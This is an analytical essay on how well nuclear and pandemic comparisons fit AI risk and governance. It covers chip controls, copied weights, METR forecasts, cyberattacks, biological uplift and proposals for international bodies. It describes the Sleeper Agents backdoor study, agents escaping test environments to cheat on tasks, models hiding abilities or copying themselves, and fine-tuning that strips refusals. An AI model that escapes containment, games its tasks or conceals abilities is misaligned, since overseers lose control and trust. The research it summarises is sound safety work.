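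Advanced computer chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks or months. Klyman and Piliero think AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, but they accept that both require a scarce physical input. Few companies supply advanced chips, so a government that wants to restrict them has few firms to deal with. According to AI Frontiers, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, relying on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while the American company NVIDIA dominates their design.

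The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material also works for chips, because they come from known production lines and a buyer who passes on 10,000 of them has 10,000 fewer. In 2024 work that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments have leverage over chips that they lack over data and algorithms, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers.

Keeping track of chips would still work less well than keeping track of uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so a hidden store is harder to find, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips into China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas the 25-kilogram figure for uranium reflects the physics of a chain reaction, which does not change.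 A chip threshold that is sensible this year could therefore miss dangerous models next year.

AI Frontiers goes too far in concluding that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning none that some states can keep from others. Nuclear controls leaked too, as when the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The same article also argues that nuclear weapons have a binary value, in that even one old bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, leaks in chip controls are easier to tolerate, because a control that stops most of a rival's chips still leaves that rival weaker, whereas a nuclear control that lets through enough uranium for one bomb has failed. The exception is any ability that is dangerous as soon as a model has it, such as competent help with making a pathogen.

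Material accounting stops working once training ends. Training uses chips to produce numbers called weights, which are stored in a computer file. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. An inspector who checked the files before and after a theft would find nothing missing, whereas a theft of enriched uranium would reduce the stock.

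The thief would still need chips to run the model, but very few. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold that one-terabyte file, while training the model took tens of thousands of chips. Restricting chips therefore limits who can make a frontier model and how many copies a thief can run at once, but it does little to stop a thief from running one copy.

Safeguards also work less well on a copied AI model than on a stolen nuclear weapon. During the cold war, American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating unless the correct code is entered, and the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. A thief would struggle to detonate a bomb locked this way. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model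 a little further on new examples.

Many developers also publish weights on purpose, so that anyone can download and adapt them. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who could find "no comparable analog" to this in nuclear weapons. In July 2026, the American blogger thezvi argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let everybody publish whatever model they like and deal with catastrophic risks.

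Some defenders of the nuclear comparison accept nearly all of this. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), written by a former American nuclear war planner, grants that "AI has no plutonium" and that people can copy weights. It proposes controlling what remains visible: advanced chips, large training clusters, military deployment, and a few forbidden missions such as letting AI authorise a strategic attack. This narrower approach is sensible and would do some good, but it would not help much after a thief or a careless company had released the weights of a model that was dangerous in anybody's hands.

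### What an inspector could find

Uranium and plutonium leave distinctive traces, and Afina and Lewis point out that inspectors can detect tiny ones on a routine visit. A large AI data centre is also fairly easy to find, because it is an enormous building that uses as much electricity as a city. But it is hard to tell from outside what its chips are computing, since training a new model looks much like answering customers' questions with an old one.

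How much this matters depends on what inspectors need to check. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification, or checking that parties are keeping an agreement, that writers on AI often treat as one. IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material in a civilian programme stays in civilian use. Under arms control treaties, by contrast, rival states check one another's compliance with particular limits, and the methods vary widely. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, while a worldwide network of sensors detects nuclear tests from a distance. Verifying an AI agreement might require checking only that nobody is running more than a certain number of chips together, which is far easier than checking what every copy of every model is doing.

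Among the works Hatz reviews, Baker (2023) is the most hopeful about verification. He argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than nuclear problems that states have already solved, provided they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Panda and McKeon, who have long experience of nuclear weapons policy, warn that the main obstacles to verification were political.

Nuclear detection keeps changing too. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describes a race between technologies that help states acquire a bomb secretly and technologies that help others detect them. For now, the comparison on detection holds for the largest training sites but not for a copied model running on a few rented machines.

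### Who builds it, and how fast it changes

Governments built nuclear weapons and still own all of them, whereas companies build AI, mostly for commercial reasons. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. The Federation of American Scientists puts the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. The American government ran nuclear research and could build safeguards into it, but with AI, as Gates also complained, it is trying to influence work that others lead.

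An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and War on the Rocks compares this with the head of an AI company deciding to release a powerful model. Both arrangements put a great deal of trust in one person. But a launch kills people within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, through what other people do with it. That may leave time to intervene, or there may be nobody in particular to stop.

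Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to regulating AI than it looks. In the United States, companies own and run most nuclear power stations under licence from a strict regulator. But private ownership does rule out an agreement that covers only what governments do, as most nuclear arms treaties did. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space.

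Speed is a more serious difference. Nuclear weapons changed fast at first. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945 and a hydrogen device some 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb in 1952. After that, the materials that inspectors had to watch stayed the same, which gave the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty time to catch up. Kluth's September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, describes great advances in AI within a few months. At that rate, a treaty that took 25 years to negotiate would cover systems that no longer existed. The early, unsettled years of the nuclear age are a reasonable guide to AI in 2026, but the orderly regime that people usually want to copy came later.

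### Using a weapon and losing control of a system

A nuclear weapon sits in its silo until somebody launches it. The great fears of the cold war were that people would launch an attack, respond to a false alarm, or enter a crisis in which neither side could back down. AI can also do harm when somebody uses it to attack, but many of those who fear it could cause human extinction are worried about a system that pursues aims of its own and that its makers cannot stop.

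Kluth tries to bridge the gap with a scenario from Thomas Schelling, an American economist and strategist, in which two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to strike one, since both would burn, but either can put pressure on the other by raising the risk of an accident. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Kluth sees the same danger in the AI race, where each company or country is afraid to slow down first. The comparison describes the race well, but in Schelling's scenario the only actors are the two enemies, and what they lose control of is the crisis. An AI system that hid its abilities or copied itself elsewhere would be a new kind of participant, and nuclear strategy has little to offer about that.

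Reactor accidents are a slightly closer comparison for loss of control over AI. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators running a safety test lost control of a reactor they did not fully understand. They meant no harm, and no enemy was involved. The comparison is limited because a reactor does not adapt to the people trying to shut it down, but it suggests that people worried about loss of control may have more to learn from nuclear power than from nuclear weapons.

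The weapons comparison is stronger for deliberate use. The Townhall columnist takes one rule from nuclear command, that a named human must remain accountable for the decision, and applies it to AI that could run cyberattacks or design biological threats. The rule transfers easily because it applies to people and does not depend on what the weapon is made of, but it cannot bind a terrorist who has downloaded a model.

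### What scholars use the comparison for

Researchers keep going back to nuclear history even though AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways. Hatz set out to learn what they get from it. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular military uses of AI. The remaining 43 works fall into four groups.

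The first group deals with the early years of nuclear technology, and often with secrecy. Grace (2015) studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret before anyone had a bomb, with limited or ambiguous success. Ord (2022) looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He reasons that if even that project's security failed, an AI company cannot count on a long lead over its rivals, so it should not put off safety work until the last moment.

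The second group of works is about rivalry between states. Most of these scholars do not call AI development as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a weapon system, but they accept that military AI could produce one. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined a model of nuclear rivalry with a model of companies racing for a patent, neither of which would have been enough alone. They found that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging a competitor to deploy an immature system sooner, and that competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

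The third group covers international institutions, including the much-discussed idea of an IAEA for AI, and raises many doubts. The fourth, on safety rules within a country, is the most optimistic. Some of its proposals come from nuclear power, such as requiring a developer to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, so the regulator doesn't have to prove the system dangerous. Others come from nuclear liability law, which usually holds a plant's operator responsible for an accident and requires it to carry insurance.

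These works support Hatz's view that the comparison can be useful even where the cases differ. Some authors have adapted deterrence to AI in a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Others take the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead, and Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the 1940s idea of international control. None of the differences listed so far undermines these uses.

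The way she chose the works calls for some caution, because it would have excluded a writer who thought the comparison useless and so drew no recommendations from nuclear history. The 43 works show what the comparison can do for people who already find it helpful, but not how often it misleads.

### How good the nuclear record is

Most critics assume that nuclear governance worked and ask whether it would work for AI. LaRoche and Panda question that assumption. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. According to Digi24's summary of their essay, much of the difference is due to causes other than treaties and inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan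 and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. LaRoche and Panda also think luck played a large part in 81 years without nuclear war, and cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

One of their examples, that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, is doubtful, because Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Iraq was secretly working on a bomb in the late 1980s. Afina and Lewis, who otherwise consider IAEA inspections extraordinarily successful, name Iraq in those years as the exception. The larger argument still holds. If American pressure and high costs did much to limit the spread of the bomb, an AI agency with only the IAEA's powers behind it would achieve less than its supporters hope. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from the following month, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent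 than building international frameworks, and should come first.

### Which comparisons the objections defeat

Most of these objections cast doubt on a particular remedy rather than on the claim that AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons.

| Objection | Comparison of scale | Comparison of mechanism | Comparison of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has not yet killed large numbers of people | Weakened, because it rests on forecasts | Unaffected | Harder to win support for |
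| AI has peaceful uses everywhere | Unaffected | Weakened | Bans and licences cost more |
| Anyone who has the weights can copy them | Unaffected, or strengthened | Defeated for finished models | Defeated for finished models, but not for chips |
| Companies build AI | Unaffected | Weakened | Defeated for agreements that cover only governments' own programmes, but not for licensing |
| AI changes within months | Unaffected | Holds only for the early nuclear years | Defeated for fixed limits and slow treaties |
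| Nuclear governance owed much to pressure and luck | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weakened, even if AI were exactly like the bomb |

The ease of copying is the most damaging of these objections, and it also weakens some of the remedies that the critics prefer. Afina and Lewis recommend something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would let AI products onto the market in stages, and AI Frontiers also lists the FDA as a model for regulation. But an AI regulator could not recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded the way a drug regulator can recall pills after discovering a dangerous side effect. It would have to find the danger before release and prevent the model from being stolen until then.

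## What carries over from pandemics to AI, and what does not

The comparison with pandemics seems to suit AI where the nuclear one is weakest, because viruses, unlike bombs, copy themselves. The 2023 extinction statement named pandemics alongside AI without saying what the two have in common, and other people have since suggested four parallels. Some say that AI is growing exponentially and that most people will notice too late. Others say that AI-driven attacks could spread like an infection, that AI companies resemble laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, or that governments could act as fast on AI as they did on COVID-19. The claim that AI could help someone start a real pandemic describes a direct link between the two rather than a similarity, and it needs evidence from biology.

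### Noticing too late

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, asked readers of his essay *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) to "think back to February 2020", when few people were worried about a virus spreading overseas. About three weeks later, people's lives had changed. He thought AI had reached the same stage, when warnings seem overblown. Pavón says in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the essay has been read more than 70 million times.

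The arithmetic behind the argument is sound. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has reached

*N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)*

Suppose ten people in a city of ten million catch a new virus, and the total doubles every three days, roughly as it did in Britain in early March 2020. After 15 days, 320 people have caught it. After 30 days, the total is about 10,000, or one person in a thousand, and residents begin to hear of someone who is ill. The total passes 300,000 on day 45, and by day 60 it would exceed the city's population, though real epidemics slow down before that as the virus runs out of people to infect. Hardly anyone sees a case in the first 30 days, and every three days of delay doubles the number of people infected by the time the city acts.

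The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called February 2020 a "lost month" in its November 2025 report. It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. Delay is especially likely because most people underestimate exponential growth.

The best-known evidence that AI is growing in this way comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

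Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. The table extends the trend from 27 hours and compares it with METR's earlier estimate of a seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

| Length of task | Date reached if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date reached if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
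| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |

### What could break the trend

A virus spreads because each case causes more cases. AI time horizons have grown largely because companies bought more chips and hired more researchers, so growth could slow if the money ran short. But companies now also use AI to develop AI, which creates some feedback. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, so outsiders cannot check this.

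METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress in algorithms, chips or data, but was not confident that there was none. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, would by then already take up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. The latest doubling time is a little longer than the 89 days that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave in January for models since 2024, though METR has since changed the tasks.

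The horizons are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Growth is so fast that an error of that size in the horizons moves every date in the table's middle column by only just over four months.

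A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate the length of real task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. If the length of real tasks grew as fast as the benchmark estimates, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or 18 months. Naam argues that it is growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

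OpenAI's figures still show its agents improving rapidly. The company's *Research acceleration* reports that their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. In October they also succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle had at least doubled in seven months. The agents remain weak where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

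In an epidemic the number that doubles is the number of sick people, whereas a time horizon measures a model's ability. Even if the trend holds, progress from 27-hour tasks to 54-hour ones does not itself harm anyone. The damage might come all at once, when a model becomes able to do one particular thing, or it might lag years behind. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026) summarises the objection that AI will affect one industry at a time, whereas COVID hit everybody in March 2020. Pavón adds that AI has to get past purchasing departments, liability rules and the inertia of large organisations. These are good replies to a forecast about office jobs, but weaker replies to one about hacking, because criminals don't need corporate approval to use AI.

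### Jurkovic's letter

Nikola Jurkovic, one of the METR researchers behind the new time-horizon estimates, published an open letter on 26 November 2026 warning that AI could cause more disruption in 2027 than COVID did. Webdunia's *2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI*, a Hindi account, lists three ways he thought this could happen. An AI system could escape control and get into critical infrastructure, someone could use AI to make a biological weapon, or careless leaders could hand too much power to AI systems. He put the chance of a takeover or a severe breakdown of ordinary life by the end of 2027 at 5 to 20 per cent. Without a deliberate slowdown, he thought the chance that AI would destroy or disempower humanity by the end of 2030 was close to 50 per cent.

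Jurkovic compares AI with COVID by scale, and he acknowledges that the damage from AI in 2026 was mainly economic. COVID killed millions of people and closed schools in most countries, so AI would have to become far more harmful within 13 months to surpass it. His dates are early even among people who worry about AI takeover. Most of them expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

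He also advised people to keep two weeks of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking failed. That is sensible at a much lower probability than 5 per cent, because it costs little and also helps in a flood. Days later Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave similar advice when he suggested opening a second bank account, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

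### Contagion through shared software

On the night Jurkovic's letter appeared, hackers attacked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Some online services were unavailable for more than 48 hours, though payments continued. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said afterwards on Times Radio that Britain was heading for "something potentially as dramatic as Covid", which he called an issue of national resilience.

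An essay on the website Savage Minds compares cyberattacks with pandemics and quotes Lawrence. A virus spreads among people who meet, and a cyberattack can spread among organisations that use the same software. Both can shut down daily life, and governments have underfunded defences against both. The essay's best example is an attack on the software firm Optimizely, which exposed people visiting the websites of 178 organisations to code that steals card details.

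No one has reported that the DWP attack spread. Jacqui Smith, a minister, told LBC that she did not believe the hackers had got any further (*Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham inferred from the attack's speed and nature that the hackers had used AI tools, but the government has not named the tools. Officials took services offline as a precaution, a measure roughly like quarantine.

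People use the word "contagion" for two kinds of outbreak that epidemiologists distinguish. In a common-source outbreak, people fall ill from the same source, such as a contaminated well, and closing the well ends the outbreak. In a propagated outbreak, patients infect others, and the outbreak keeps growing as long as each case causes more than one new case on average. The Optimizely attack resembles a common-source outbreak. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* describes similar cases, in which hacks of software shared by European supermarkets let suppliers' meat fridges warm up. Many organisations suffered because they relied on the same supplier, and the harm did not have to spread from one to another.

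Computer attacks can also spread. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry copied itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A patch is like a vaccine that a company can distribute worldwide within hours, whereas the first COVID vaccines took most of a year. But a virus mutates at random, while an attacker with a capable AI model can deliberately search for flaws that existing patches don't fix.

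AI has so far mostly made familiar attacks cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting in November were not new, and that AI tools let them do nothing ordinary hackers couldn't. Attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The volume has also grown. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that Burnham told MPs the Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Lawrence's comparison is therefore reasonable as a warning about shared software and weak defences. It is of little use for estimating deaths, which would depend on what failed and for how long.

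### The laboratory

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study a danger before it arises naturally. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu until it passed between ferrets through the air. Supporters said the work showed which mutations to watch for. Critics said an accident with the altered virus could start a pandemic.

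The March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development listed gain-of-function research among the technologies society had already paused. The American government stopped funding such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, and resumed three years later with a review of each proposal.

Some AI safety research closely matches this. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to deceive. The models wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and it was useful to learn this before such behaviour arose by accident. The researchers call such systems "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

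Most AI development is less like this virus research. Virologists make a virus more dangerous because they want to learn about the danger, whereas companies make models more capable because they want to sell them, and the danger is a side effect. The charge of recklessness is also weaker against AI companies, because the benefits of their work are much larger and less speculative than those of the ferret experiments.

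The comparison is strongest for accidents during testing. Smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978 and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Four of the recent escapes from AI test environments happened at Anthropic, which had told its models they were in a simulation although someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* warned of agents from leading companies that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks.

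An escaped virus multiplies without the laboratory's help. The models in these incidents acted on outside systems, but they were still running on computers that people could switch off. That difference would disappear if a model copied its own weights to computers elsewhere.

Laboratory rules are also hard to transfer. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the four biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens. Biologists usually know which pathogen they are handling, but an AI company has to choose its precautions before it knows what a new model can do. The American government could pause gain-of-function experiments in 2014 because it funded them. AI companies fund their own research, so a similar pause would need a law.

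### Whether governments will move fast again

Yoshua Bengio is more hopeful about government action on AI than most people who share his fears. In September 2026 he told The Guardian, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, that governments had moved quickly once they saw that COVID threatened public safety and their own futures. He thought they were approaching the same point with AI, because recent incidents and insiders' warnings were changing public opinion.

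Britain provides some support for this. When Burnham took office in July 2026, AI seemed peripheral to him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week. The DWP attack followed, and the government's AI Security Institute warned in a letter, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Within days, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

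But that speed came after an attack, and governments were also late in responding to COVID. The UK inquiry summed up the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late". Burnham hopes for an agreement around a summit in November 2027. If METR's trend continues, AI time horizons will be ten times as long by then.

Governments also had advantages in 2020 that they lack with AI. Each could protect its own people by closing schools and borders, without waiting for other countries to act. Britain cannot slow down companies in California, and Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown because he does not want to lose America's lead over China. No industry lobbied to keep the virus, which had no users and brought no benefits, whereas more than a billion people use AI and many of them would object to losing it.

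Health officials could count cases and deaths every day, and despite gaps, the counts showed whether an epidemic was growing and whether a measure had worked. There is no agreed daily count of harm from AI. Reports of AI-assisted attacks are a start, but their number also rises when victims get better at recognising AI.

Finally, public health had a long record of countermeasures against pandemics. Cities were quarantining ships in the fourteenth century. Chinese scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine on 2 December that year. By contrast, the AI Security Institute warned Burnham that current AI safety measures may be inadequate. Bengio's proposed system, Scientist AI, would assess an agent's actions and flag harmful ones. It is still in development, with up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. The most obvious tool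 available now is to stop training larger models. Like a lockdown, this is crude and expensive, but it can be used before anyone fully understands the threat.

### Early warnings, emergency powers and trust

People who compare warnings about AI to the warnings about COVID in February 2020 have chosen a case in which the warnings were right. A warning that resembles those may still be false. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic. They had reasons for concern, as people did in 2020. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

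The columnist Thomas Friedman blames COVID and the attacks of 11 September 2001 on a "failure of imagination", and would rather cry wolf over AI than overlook a real danger. But false alarms can make people ignore later warnings that are true, as happens in the fable. A warning does less damage to trust if it includes a specific prediction and a date, so that people can check it. Jurkovic's letter does this better than most, because people can check at the end of 2027 whether AI has disrupted life more than COVID did.

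Governments can also imagine the wrong disaster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It had planned mainly for influenza, and for coping with deaths rather than preventing the spread. Governments that prepare for a power cut caused by AI may be just as unready for a poisoner who secretly gets help from an AI model.

COVID showed how quickly legislatures will grant emergency powers. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, with most of its temporary powers due to expire after two years. The main lockdown rules in England took effect before Parliament voted on them. In Hungary, parliament let the government rule by decree with no fixed end date. Emergency powers over AI could easily include an expiry date too, but this precaution suits epidemics better. An epidemic eventually subsides, while AI will probably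 be more capable when the powers expire than when they were granted.

The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists also fell, from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. The Savage Minds essay shows how such distrust can extend to AI. It accepts that a digital pandemic is plausible, but predicts that governments will use "AI readiness" to bring in compulsory digital identity, and notes that security firms sell protection against the catastrophe they warn about. The essay offers no evidence of such a plan. But for readers who came out of COVID with these suspicions, comparing AI with COVID may be a reason to distrust the speaker.

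### AI and biological weapons

AI models have been able to answer many virology questions for some time. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues gave expert virologists difficult practical questions in their own specialities. The experts averaged 22 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent.

Answering questions is easier than growing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (2026), describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (nearly 7 per cent). With numbers this small, the trial could have detected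 only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot from the summer of 2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but poor evidence about people with some training, who may be the more dangerous users. It is also out of date. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower threshold of concern, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with novel ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that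 such tests would predict a sudden jump in capability.

According to Ward's *Our enemies are working out how to bring Britain to a standstill*, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, singled out biological weapons as the most worrying misuse of AI but said that the danger had not yet been realised. In 2025 the evidence showed "no clear help for novices". In 2026 a developer treated its own model as potentially useful to a weapon-maker, though there had been no known attack. Anyone using such a model would still have to obtain materials, so checks on orders for synthetic DNA could stop some attempts, and faster vaccine production would limit the damage from the rest.

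## The comparison as an argument for international control

Viruses and copied AI models can both cross any border, so people who fear either tend to want rules that cover every country. Those worried about AI argue that it could do catastrophic harm and that no government can protect its people alone. They conclude that governments need a shared body to set limits and check that everyone keeps to them. This sounds practical because such a body already exists for nuclear technology.

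### An IAEA for AI

On 22 May 2023, eight days before the extinction statement, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases. Weaker models would be exempt. The post gave nuclear energy as an example of a technology so dangerous that the world could not just react to problems as they arose.

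Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. He said scientists had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", which was a stronger claim than the extinction statement had made.

Guterres then appointed an expert advisory body, which considered the IAEA model and declined to recommend it. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the experts wrote that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. For the time being they proposed a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments, and the General Assembly set up both in 2025. The panel can assess evidence about the risks but has no right to enter laboratories. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer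 robots’*, it warned in the summer of 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users".

Guterres still draws on nuclear history, but the examples he takes from it have changed. Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025) quoted him in September citing nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases where countries had agreed rules and built institutions. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he named nuclear energy alongside aviation and medicine in a speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He argued that people trust these technologies because governments held their makers to account.

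The newer comparison, with reactors and aircraft, is easier to defend. Companies build all three, and people can want AI's makers held responsible without believing that AI is as deadly as a bomb. But the comparison gives less support to the case for a global body, because national regulators license reactors and the IAEA's safety standards are mostly advisory.

The AI companies have also moved away from the IAEA as a model. By July 2026 Altman was calling for an international forum led by the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and could later have to pass the tests to sell in the American market. Dario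 Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. All three plans give the United States the central role, and Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese companies to submit their models.

### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak announced on 7 June 2023 that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit, he quoted the extinction statement, including its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity could lose control of it. He then said that people need not lose sleep over this, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

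Sunak used the comparison to argue for attention and research. His model for an international institution was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews evidence but does not carry out inspections.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release. Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and other countries hosted further summits, but no government accepted binding limits or inspections.

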